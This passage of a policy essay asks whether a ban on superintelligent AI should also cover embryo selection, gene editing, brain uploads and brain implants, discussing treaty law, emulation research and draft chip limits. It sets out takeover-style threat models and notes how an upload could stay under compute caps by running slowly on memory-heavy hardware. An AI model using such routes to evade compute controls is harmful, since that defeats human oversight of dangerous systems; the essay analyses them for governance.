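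Joe Allen covers transhumanism for *War Room*, the programme of Steve Bannon, who signed FLI's statement. In *Dark Aeon* (2023), Allen treats AI, brain implants and genetic engineering as parts of one spiritual revolt against being human. He has sided with those who want to stop superintelligence. On the other technologies, he emphasises refusal by individuals and communities and is much less definite about what a law should say. A law based on his view would cover every route to superintelligence, but it would need to define which implants count as medicine, and a general hostility to merging with machines doesn't settle which ones do.

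### A treaty to protect the human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health law specialists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Under it, each country would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with intentional heritable genetic changes. The ban applied to pregnancies, so it left room for laboratory research.

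Their main reason was political. They predicted that posthumans would see ordinary humans as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. They therefore described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that no scientist, company or single country has the authority to change a species that belongs to everyone, and that anyone who wants to try should first have to make the case for it.

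The argument about authority now looks stronger than the prediction of genocide. It resembles campaigners' current argument that AI companies are taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The prediction depends on a large and visible difference between two populations, and a few edited genes would not create one. It also includes violence by unaltered humans against altered ones. A treaty that described altered children as a threat to the species might make such violence more likely, because some of those children would be born despite the treaty.

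The proposed convention would have missed several routes to superintelligence. Choosing among embryos changes nobody's genes, so repeated selection over many generations would arguably be lawful. Yet it might eventually produce the divided species that the drafters feared. Drugs, implants and uploads would also fall outside the convention because they involve no pregnancy. Governments never adopted it. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty on cloning, but its members disagreed about whether to ban cloning for research as well, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

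### The law on heritable editing

Europe already had a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997 and has been ratified by about thirty countries. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", which rules out genetic enhancement even for a consenting adult. Annas, Andrews and Isasi did not go that far. The article also forbids modifications that aim to change the genes of any descendants, even to prevent disease. Germany and the United Kingdom have not signed the convention, but both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws.

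Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies on embryo editing in 2020 and found relevant documents for 96 countries. Of these countries, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used a recurring budget provision to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of the practice, so they can't lawfully go ahead.

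The prohibitions have not stopped every attempt. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a third child with an edited genome was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal code. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing, perhaps of five years, after which each country could decide under agreed conditions. In 2023 the organisers of an international summit said heritable editing was still unacceptable. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

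Scientists who support a moratorium mostly cite safety and the lack of public agreement. If editing became safe, many of them would consider using it against serious disease, and the law would then have to separate treatment from enhancement, as Torres fears. Restrictions also differ by method. A clinic that edited an embryo for intelligence would break the law in most countries with a policy, but in some of them, including the United States, it could legally select the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence.

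### Prisco's case against any ban

Prisco rejects even the ban on ASI. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), he writes that humanity has a "cosmic destiny and duty" to give birth to superintelligent "mind children". He hopes that flesh-and-blood humans will stay relevant, but in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares he says that today's humanity will eventually give way to something smarter, which he thinks of as his grandchildren. He doesn't want a sudden extinction, but he openly accepts the gradual terminal extinction that Torres accuses others of concealing.

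Unlike Yudkowsky, Prisco and Torres think nobody can solve alignment. Torres concludes that nobody should ever build ASI. Prisco concludes that the builders should go ahead, because he expects any real superintelligence to have a wider range of values than ours, with room for compassion. "It will not be a thing, but a person", he writes in Mindplex. Yudkowsky believed roughly the same in the 1990s, and Prisco says he prefers the young Yudkowsky. Prisco supports this view only by extrapolating from humans, who have some compassion for other sentient beings. But an AI did not evolve in families and groups as humans did.

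He also has practical objections. FLI's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. He argues that if the West banned ASI, China would continue, rogue states and criminals might too, and one clever person might make a breakthrough with a single chip. He thinks only a good superintelligence could really protect against a bad one.

The enforcement problem is serious, and a ban that only the West observed might well be worse than none. MIRI's proposed coalition includes China for that reason. But Prisco's alternative is hard to reconcile with his own view of alignment, because if nobody can give a superintelligence its values, nobody can ensure that a good one exists or arrives first.

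Prisco compares the risk from ASI to the risk that a gunman might shoot him when he goes outdoors. He anticipates the objection that ASI could kill everyone, and replies that one malicious person with an engineered plague could too. But people who go for a walk risk mostly their own lives, and the possibility of a plague doesn't entitle anyone to add a second danger. Prisco's argument should trouble a transhumanist who believes in individual choice, because it would commit billions of people to a cosmic duty they don't share.

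### The right to alter one's own body

In *Morphological Freedom* (2001), Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, argues for a right to modify one's own body as one wishes. He derives it from the rights to live and to pursue happiness, which most people accept. People need control of their own bodies to exercise those rights, and some can pursue happiness only by changing their bodies. Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but don't have to help or pay. It also protects people who refuse to change. The disabled scholars whom Torres defends could appeal to it against pressure from government or fashion to become normal.

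Sandberg's argument counts heavily against extending a ban on superintelligence to adults who enhance themselves. To enforce such a ban, a state would have to decide how intelligent a citizen may become and then examine people's brains. Yudkowsky's plan for adults is consistent with morphological freedom because it relies on volunteers. His doubts about parents who refuse upgrades for their children are harder to reconcile with that freedom.

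Morphological freedom doesn't obviously extend to embryos, because an embryo's body isn't its parents' body. Parents who want to edit an embryo must appeal instead to reproductive freedom or the child's interests. Both are respectable arguments, but the child will have its own claim to the body its parents altered. The usual reply is that no child chooses its genes anyway. This is true, and it helps justify preventing a disease that nearly everyone would want to avoid, but it gives less support to a risky change that mainly serves the parents' ambitions or a plan to save the world.

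Torres argues in Tech Policy Press that an upload can't be the same person as the original, because software can run as two copies and a self can't be in France and China at once. This shows that two copies can't both be the original, but it leaves open whether a single upload would be the same person, which philosophers still dispute.

Morphological freedom gives limited help whether or not the upload is the same person as the original. If the upload is a new person, the original's consent can't cover what anyone does to it afterwards, and scanning that destroys the brain is closer to suicide than to self-improvement. If the upload is the same person, the right survives the transfer, and the upload may then claim a right to rewrite its own mind. The claim that protected it from compulsory alteration by the state would also protect its first steps towards superintelligence.

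Danger to others limits this right as it limits every other liberty. People may change their own bodies in almost any way, but they may not have a bomb implanted. The government should have to show that an enhanced adult is dangerous, and being more intelligent than other people is not in itself a danger. It might have much better evidence of danger from an upload that could copy itself thousands of times. In a human–AI merger, a person's right over their own body doesn't make the connected AI lawful.

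### Pearce's biological superintelligence

David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, expects superintelligence to develop from humans. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) he describes people who edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to make better edits. He wants to use the same technology to abolish suffering. He thinks a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have to understand pleasure and pain by feeling them. Digital computers will never do this, in his view, because they can't combine their separate operations into one conscious experience.

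If Pearce is right, neither Prisco's grandchildren nor uploads would have an inner life. Yudkowsky's "beings of light" in a computing fabric would also lack one, at least on digital hardware. Many philosophers and scientists reject Pearce's account of consciousness, and nobody knows how to test it conclusively. It also does little to answer Yudkowsky's fear of AI, because a system that felt nothing could still design a virus or take control of a power grid. Pearce's theory therefore gives no reason to relax a ban on ASI.

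A permanent ban on ASI would hinder Pearce's goals far less than Prisco's or Yudkowsky's, because the future he wants doesn't depend on machines. The law on heritable editing is a much greater obstacle to him. His programme requires parents to pass on genes edited for happiness as well as intelligence, which Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids.

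## Whether enhanced humans, uploads and mergers pose the same dangers as AI

A superintelligent AI would be dangerous for several largely unrelated reasons. Its operators, or the AI itself, could copy it onto as many chips as they could get, run it faster than any person thinks, and rewrite it. Nobody would know for certain what its goals were. A mind that began as a human might have only some of these properties. It also matters whether research towards such a mind would help people build AI, and whether inspectors could detect that research.

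### What embryo selection can do

Enhanced humans have almost none of the properties of software. Nobody can copy an adult, make neurons fire a hundred times faster, or rewrite a grown brain by changing the genes that helped build it.

The method that clinics can use now is embryo selection. It relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait. For IQ, the expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring of a couple's embryos is roughly

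gain ≈ *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo should beat the average (1.54 for ten embryos), 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population. The division by two is there because siblings differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people do.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated that parents choosing among ten embryos would gain about 3 points with the best 2016 score, and at most about 9 with scores of this type. An online tool from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, now gives an estimate of about 7 points for ten embryos, according to a discussion in Aporia, a magazine friendly to the practice. Under the formula, a 7-point gain implies a score that explains about 18% of the variation. The 7-point estimate comes from the seller and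 assumes that the chosen embryo always implants, but many embryos don't.

Scores also tend to predict less accurately within families. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at UC Davis, notes that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Such a score partly reflects the home that well-educated parents provide, which choosing an embryo doesn't change.

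Comparing siblings is the best way to remove this error, because they share parents and a household. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on siblings in two cohorts, one of them a sample of 4,642 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It reports direct genetic effects that carry over between populations, which answers part of Merchant's criticism. Even so, the essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selecting embryos does little for a continuous trait such as intelligence, whereas choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of a disease could nearly halve that risk in some cases.

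Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. With the score that Herasight's figure implies, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about 15 points, only twice as much as the best of ten. Gene editing could go further because it isn't limited to variants that the parents carry. But its effects are harder to predict, because a score shows which variants accompany high ability, and the variant that causes the difference is often a different one nearby on the same chromosome.

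An embryo selected today would start work as a researcher in about 2050. Unless the parents were already extraordinary, a gain of seven IQ points would not make that researcher as capable as von Neumann, let alone more capable. A power grab by enhanced people would therefore be about as dangerous as one by ordinary people, and there would be decades of warning. The genetic research also doesn't help AI developers much, because a list of genetic variants doesn't show them how to write a learning algorithm.

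### From a fly's brain to a human's

Uploads would have nearly all the properties of software, but they are much further off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the inner workings that cause behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

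Researchers begin with a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. They have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A fully checked map of the larval zebrafish brain should follow soon. By 2025, researchers had mapped mammalian brains only about a cubic millimetre at a time, which is about 0.2% of a mouse brain and roughly a millionth of a human one. In the human sample, experts had fully checked just 104 of some 16,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many as the fly.

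A connectome gives only the wiring, so modellers also need recordings of the living brain to set up an emulation and test it. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts reached about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons. These recordings usually lasted minutes or hours and were too slow to catch single spikes. One of the most advanced tests, ZAPBench, gives a model ten seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity and scores its prediction of the next thirty, across more than 70,000 neurons. Passing it would be far from proof that the model learns or behaves like the fish.

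In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 very simplified neurons, to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed signals between the two, and the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the team chose by hand how activity in a few neurons would steer the body.

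*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the more damaging point that the virtual body could already walk and groom. A short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed) could have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes a demonstration of the problem, which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted two weeks after Eon's announcement. The team trained a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a fly's body. If that is possible, lifelike movement is very weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly.

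Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Stanford researchers want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model would probably be closer to the diary example than to an upload.

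*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. Experts correcting the human sample needed over 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. AI is quickly making this work less expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish work at roughly $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. Even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Much better AI might make a human upload feasible in a decade or two, though a halt to AI would also limit that help.

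### A thousand copies of a kind person

Suppose a laboratory eventually emulates a brilliant and kind researcher and runs 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year, the copies would do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of thinking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the copies would do as much thinking in a year as that field does in two centuries. Physical experiments would not speed up to match, and copies of one person would share blind spots. But on problems that need only thought and computing, such as improving their own emulation, the copies would soon be far ahead of everyone else.

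Good intentions might not make uploads safe. Societies survive people's mistakes because one person can usually do only limited damage. A well-meaning upload with enormous power could run a physics experiment that went wrong, or sincerely conclude that everyone would be happier as part of a single mind. If it ran at 100 times human speed, an hour's conversation would feel to it like four days, so other people would find it hard to talk it out of this. Over thousands of subjective years, even a careful upload would have many chances to make a fatal mistake.

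Defenders of uploading reply that a more capable mind would also be better at foreseeing accidents, and that a laboratory could upload several very different people so that no one person's values prevailed. They also argue that an upload would start with human motives, while training gives an AI motives that its developers can't reliably choose or inspect. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, proposing that minds modelled on the brain would solve the problems of alignment and control "by avoiding them entirely". That is too optimistic, especially because the post includes coarse simulations that capture only enough of the brain's structure to behave intelligently, and these might lack human sympathy.

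Even a serious attempt at an upload could go wrong in this way. Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, through which chemicals such as dopamine alter mood and motivation across the brain. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gave the example of LSD. A dose of 100 micrograms transforms a person's state of mind because a small error of the same kind throughout the brain doesn't average out as random noise would. Another reader replied that laboratory tests would catch such an error, since LSD visibly affects even small groups of neurons. Tests might catch it, but only if someone thought to look for it.

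An accurate upload would still be much safer at first than a trained AI of equal ability. This advantage would shrink as the upload altered itself, because each change could seem like an improvement to the version making it, and after many changes the upload might have few of the original's sympathies. Someone can accept all this and still think that halting both is safer than building either.

### Brain research could produce AI first

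An attempt to build uploads might also produce the AI that its supporters hoped to prevent. Emulation researchers have to find out which details of the brain matter for thinking. An AI developer could use those findings much sooner, because the developer needs only the brain's methods of learning and reasoning, not a particular person's memories or affections. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an early 2023 LessWrong post, gives the example of the algorithms in cortical columns, small repeated units of the brain's outer layer. Someone who understood those algorithms could build a powerful AI long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain, and the AI would not inherit anyone's motives.

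A small version of this may already have happened. Another reader of the essay on Eon's fly mentioned that Chinese researchers had turned the fly's connectome into an artificial neural network and trained it to control a virtual body. The network had the fly's wiring, but its behaviour came from training.

AI has advanced rapidly without much help from brain scans, so the spillover might add little if development continued at its present pace, but it would matter far more under a halt. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that matching the brain's abilities in a brain-like way takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on that estimate a person reaches adult competence with about 10²⁴ operations, which is almost exactly the ceiling for a single training run in MIRI's draft agreement. An AI that learned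 as efficiently as a human might therefore fit under a limit chosen with much less efficient methods in mind.

### Whether merging lets humans keep up

Brain–computer interfaces are still medical devices in trials. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, describe the two best-known companies as of August 2025. Synchron threads an electrode grid into a blood vessel, which avoids open-brain surgery, and had shown a user controlling an iPad with it. Neuralink had put its implant into its first trial participants and was expanding to several countries. Both companies' participants have disabilities, and the devices mostly work with the part of the brain that controls movement. A healthy person would have no compelling reason to want one. Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, says he eventually wants to raise the bandwidth between people and computers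 "by several orders of magnitude".

*We have to Upgrade* argues for going much further. It holds that AGI is inevitable, that humans will soon lose control of it, and that even a controlled AGI would give terrible people terrible power. It concludes that humans must become superintelligent themselves, probably by connecting their brains to machines. But by its own estimates the upgrade would come too late, since humans would lose control in about six years and the upgrade would take about fifteen. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within fifteen years at essentially zero.

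Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" on a page of their book's supplement titled *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare the idea to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that can race a Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but nobody would have managed to build one before the car. They also point out that screens already deliver information to the brain very well. An implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of these.

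Even with better implants, a person would also slow down the AI they merged with. Suppose an AI does 99% of a task at 1,000 times human speed and the person does the remaining 1% at normal speed. The pair finishes about 91 times faster than an unaided human, but an AI working alone finishes 1,000 times faster. The pair can catch up only if the person does less, and if the person does nothing, the merger is just an AI. Keeping pace with AI and keeping a human in control are therefore largely incompatible goals. If the AI's motives were bad, connecting it to someone's brain would also give it a new way to influence that person.

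Most of the danger in a human–AI merger comes from the AI, so governments can regulate that part separately. An implant is small, but a frontier model runs in a data centre that inspectors can visit. Separate regulation becomes harder if the person and the AI really merge. Bublitz and colleagues point out that on many accounts an implanted device and its AI become part of the person, like an organ, and that nobody may own another person's body. A company that withdrew its model might then be removing part of a customer's mind, so governments that intend to restrict such models would do better to act before people depend on them.

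Bublitz and colleagues would restrict implants as well as the AI. They want a moratorium on selling non-medical implants until companies can test their effects on the mind, and a ban on such implants for children. They are concerned about privacy, mental health and pressure to compete at work, and these concerns apply even to an implant that isn't connected to a powerful AI.

### Whether chip limits would catch uploads

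The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Whether an upload would exceed that limit depends on how much computing a brain needs, and estimates of that differ enormously.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on whether the emulation has to reproduce only the signals between neurons or much finer chemistry. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ with a hundredfold spread. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each mouse neuron in fairly simple models. The table's figure is this range multiplied by 86 billion, the approximate number of neurons in a human brain.

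| Estimate for one human brain at normal speed | Operations per second | H100 chips | Against the limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, as used in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 10¹⁵ | about 1 | Under |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, central value | 10¹⁶ | about 10 | Under |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up from the mouse | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | about 26 to 350 | Over |
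| Sandberg and Bostrom, full range | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ | 1 to 10¹⁵ | Under or far over |

The two lowest figures are the least relevant to uploads, because copying a particular person probably takes more. Carlsmith's report, published by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, drew on consultations with more than 30 experts to estimate what it takes to match the brain's performance at tasks. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* explicitly states that its figure would not be enough to reproduce a human mind.

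Memory is probably a tighter constraint than speed. If a human brain needs the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the mouse, it would fill 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an upload kept entirely on such chips would need at least 16,000 of them, a thousand times the limit. A human-scale simulation in 2024 used 14,000 chips. But Scher and colleagues count only operations per second toward the limit, because memory matters less for AI training. Someone could therefore stay under the limit and run an upload slowly on a machine with a lot of cheap memory and few fast chips.

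A slow upload is also the least worrying kind. The 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed would need 100,000 times the computing power of one brain. Even on Carlsmith's low estimate, that is about 100,000 H100s, or more than 6,000 times the limit. Spreading the chips across thousands of small sites would still break the limit, because the draft counts chips networked to work together as one cluster. The limit would therefore probably cover a dangerous population of uploads without naming them, although it might not cover a single upload running by itself.

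Brain scanning might be even easier to police. Only a handful of facilities in the world have several of the fast electron microscopes the work requires, and a project with thousands of staff is hard to hide. A government that wanted to stop uploads altogether would also have to police scanning, because a finished upload could be copied like any other file.

Limits on chips would not affect fertility clinics or surgeons. A laboratory can read an embryo's DNA from a few cells, and an ordinary computer, perhaps in another country, can calculate its genetic score. Gene editing leaves evidence, because an edited child would carry variants that neither parent has. But a child from a selected embryo has only the parents' genes, so no test could distinguish that child from one who inherited the same genes by chance. A government could inspect clinics' records, but couples could travel abroad, as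 many already do for treatments that are illegal at home. A ban on implants would be easier to enforce because a scan can detect the device, but officials would have to scan people's heads.
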